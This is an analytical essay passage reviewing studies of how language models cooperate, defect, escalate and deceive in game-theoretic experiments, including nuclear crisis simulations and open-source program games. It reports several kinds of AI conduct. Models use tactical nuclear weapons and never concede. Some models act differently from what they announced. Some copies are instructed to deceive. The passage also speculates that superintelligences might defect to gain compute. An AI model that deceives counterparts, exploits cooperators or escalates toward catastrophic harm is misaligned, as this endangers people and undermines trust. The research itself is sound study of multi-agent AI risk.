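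### Do models cooperate when they meet again?

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most began with 24 players, a mix of language models and classic strategies such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. After each phase, strategies that scored well got more copies. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. But the models were small, such as GPT-4o mini, and each set-up ran only once.

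These differences between developers didn't last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano's 1.5%, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Knowing which developer made a model helps somewhat in predicting how current models will play, but not much in predicting how the next ones will.

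The models differed most in the last round. All knew that the game would end after ten rounds, so no opponent could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds, compared with 10–20% for people, typically. A treaty with an expiry date would be much safer with a partner like Opus. However, Affonso ran only one trial per combination for the most capable models and tested them only against fixed strategies, so we can't infer from the results how they would treat each other.

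*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models against each other in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games with the same basic conflict. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In single games, all the newer models defected almost every time. The researchers then added arrangements that make cooperation rational. The table gives the average gain as a percentage of what full cooperation would have added, first in an evenly mixed population and then after simulated selection for the most successful models.

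| Arrangement | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners with known records | 23–32% | Not measured |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

*CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the earlier example, where cooperating is in a player's interest if the discount factor is at least ½. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.8, well above that threshold. The models usually justified cooperating by their own interest, so their cooperation didn't depend on kindness. Reputation worked poorly, and telling models about their partners' earlier partners made it work slightly worse. That is a bad sign for a world in which many powers deal with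 each other only occasionally.

The software enforced the contracts, so the players could not break them. The experiment therefore tests whether AIs can find and accept a good agreement once binding promises are available. Superintelligences would first have to make their promises binding, so the success of contracts here is less reassuring than it looks.

Selection can also favour cooperation without contracts, but mistakes weaken the effect. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He then ran 500 simulations of each set-up, with selection among 12 players continuing until only one type remained. When the types started in equal numbers, the aggressive type won 2–27% of the time, compared with 33% if selection had no effect.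 When eight of the 12 players started as aggressive, that type won 12–65% of the time, compared with 67% if selection had no effect.

But when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by accident, an aggressive majority won 52–77% of the time. The cooperative strategies lost most of their advantage, probably because accidental defections set off retaliation. The simulation measures how well each type of strategy does, not which type a model would choose. Larger populations may also behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues simulated hundreds of agents and found that newer models made the overall results worse.

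### How do models handle threats?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

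The models also used their reputations. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once nuclear weapons were involved, it usually went further than it had said. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to above the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. This behavior resembles that of the declining power in Powell's model, which attacks because waiting would leave it worse off.

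Full nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into full nuclear war. Such an accident is much more dangerous when a player has already escalated almost that far.

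Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often a model would start a war. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change in GPT-5.2. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. Still, the models never chose even a symbolic concession, though they had every option for backing down. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clever negotiators will naturally find the deals that both sides prefer to war.

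### Can they use each other's code to cooperate?

Tennenholtz's program equilibrium requires players that can understand each other's programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can do this, using 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers had replaced all the meaningful names in the code.

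This is impressive but may not be good enough for a high-stakes deal. Suppose two players each want to cooperate with any cooperative program, but each misreads 12% of those programs. If their errors are independent, both cooperate only 77% of the time. The test programs also came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, a copy could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents. In simulated selection on the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over the whole population. In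 a less familiar game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over.

The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less later, when the copies could learn from past results. Powers facing a single decisive encounter would have no such results, so they would have to rely on the code.

Reading the other side's strategy might also protect the weak from the strong. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies in ordinary language. In each round, one strategy was the "dictator", which read the powerless recipient's strategy and then either split a prize equally or took all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged what each strategy implied. The best strategy shared only with recipients that would share with it if the roles were reversed. The strategy that always took everything came last.

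But that ranking depends on how Glass scored the game. Each extra unit was worth less than the one before, so receiving half of the prize once made up for giving half away about five times. If the players had valued every unit equally, the selfish strategy would have come third out of nine with the same decisions, ahead of the actual winner. Each strategy also played recipient as often as dictator. A superintelligence that was always the dictator would do best by taking everything, no matter how clearly people wrote down that they were willing to share.

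### Does training alone produce loners?

Trivedi and colleagues expect that a superintelligence trained in a world that doesn't react to it will cooperate badly once others adapt to it. They think greater ability won't solve this problem and may make it worse, because the harder an AI exploits an old pattern in others' behavior, the more reason they have to change it, which erodes the AI's advantage.

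In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. The restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, even though every system has done its job perfectly. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones like this.

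Some of the experiments support them. The newer models in *CoopEval* defected in single games, even though all would have gained from cooperating. In one of Payne's crises, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline. It read GPT-5.2's past restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, although GPT-5.2 had every reason to abandon that restraint. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

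Other results count against a strong version of the claim. The same models that defected in single games cooperated once they had repeated play or contracts, and selection made them cooperate more. Trivedi and colleagues, who want developers to design institutions along with AIs, could fairly reply that the researchers supplied these arrangements. But the results still show that training on text that doesn't respond does not stop an AI from using a good institution when it has one. The details of training also seem to matter a great deal, since results in Affonso's test ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% even though all the developers start from such text.

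They also recommend testing AIs against opponents that adapt. But practice with others isn't enough to make an AI cooperative. The 30-billion-parameter negotiator learned by bargaining, but it was rewarded for getting a better deal for itself, so it learned to take more. Developers who want cooperation would have to reward good joint results as well. The evidence seems to fit a weaker claim than the paper's title: training an AI without other agents leaves its cooperation dependent on the rules it encounters and on choices its developer may not have made deliberately.

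### From language models to superintelligences

The stakes in nearly all these experiments are points or imaginary money. *Project Deal* involved real goods, but the gains and losses belonged to the employees. A model that uses nuclear weapons in a game may be playing the part of a ruthless leader. A model that cooperates for points might defect if that could win it a continent's worth of computers.

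The models' training data also contain decades of writing about famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma, including the success of tit for tat. *CoopEval* found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suggests that familiarity may be part of the reason. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with random letters, but a model could still have recognised the game from its payoffs. There is no comparable literature on how superintelligences should divide the solar system, so results from familiar games may not carry over to problems like that.

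Shared training data may make cooperation look easier than it would be between unrelated agents. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably have similar ideas of what is fair and how a reasonable opponent behaves. The agents in some experiments are even more alike. All the program writers in the study of open-source games were copies of Kimi K2, and each population in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations used strategies from a single model. Superintelligences that had redesigned themselves many times might have much less in common.

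Perhaps the most important difference is that none of these agents could permanently disable another. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, a victim could always retaliate if the game went on. If each defection had more than a 37.5% chance of disabling the victim for good, an 80% chance of another round would no longer be enough to make cooperation rational. Payne's crises come closest to this, because 86% of them ended with one side knocking out the other inside the game. No model ever made a concession in these crises, but they differ from the other experiments in too many ways to show that the knockouts were the reason. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding a knockout move to an ordinary repeated game.
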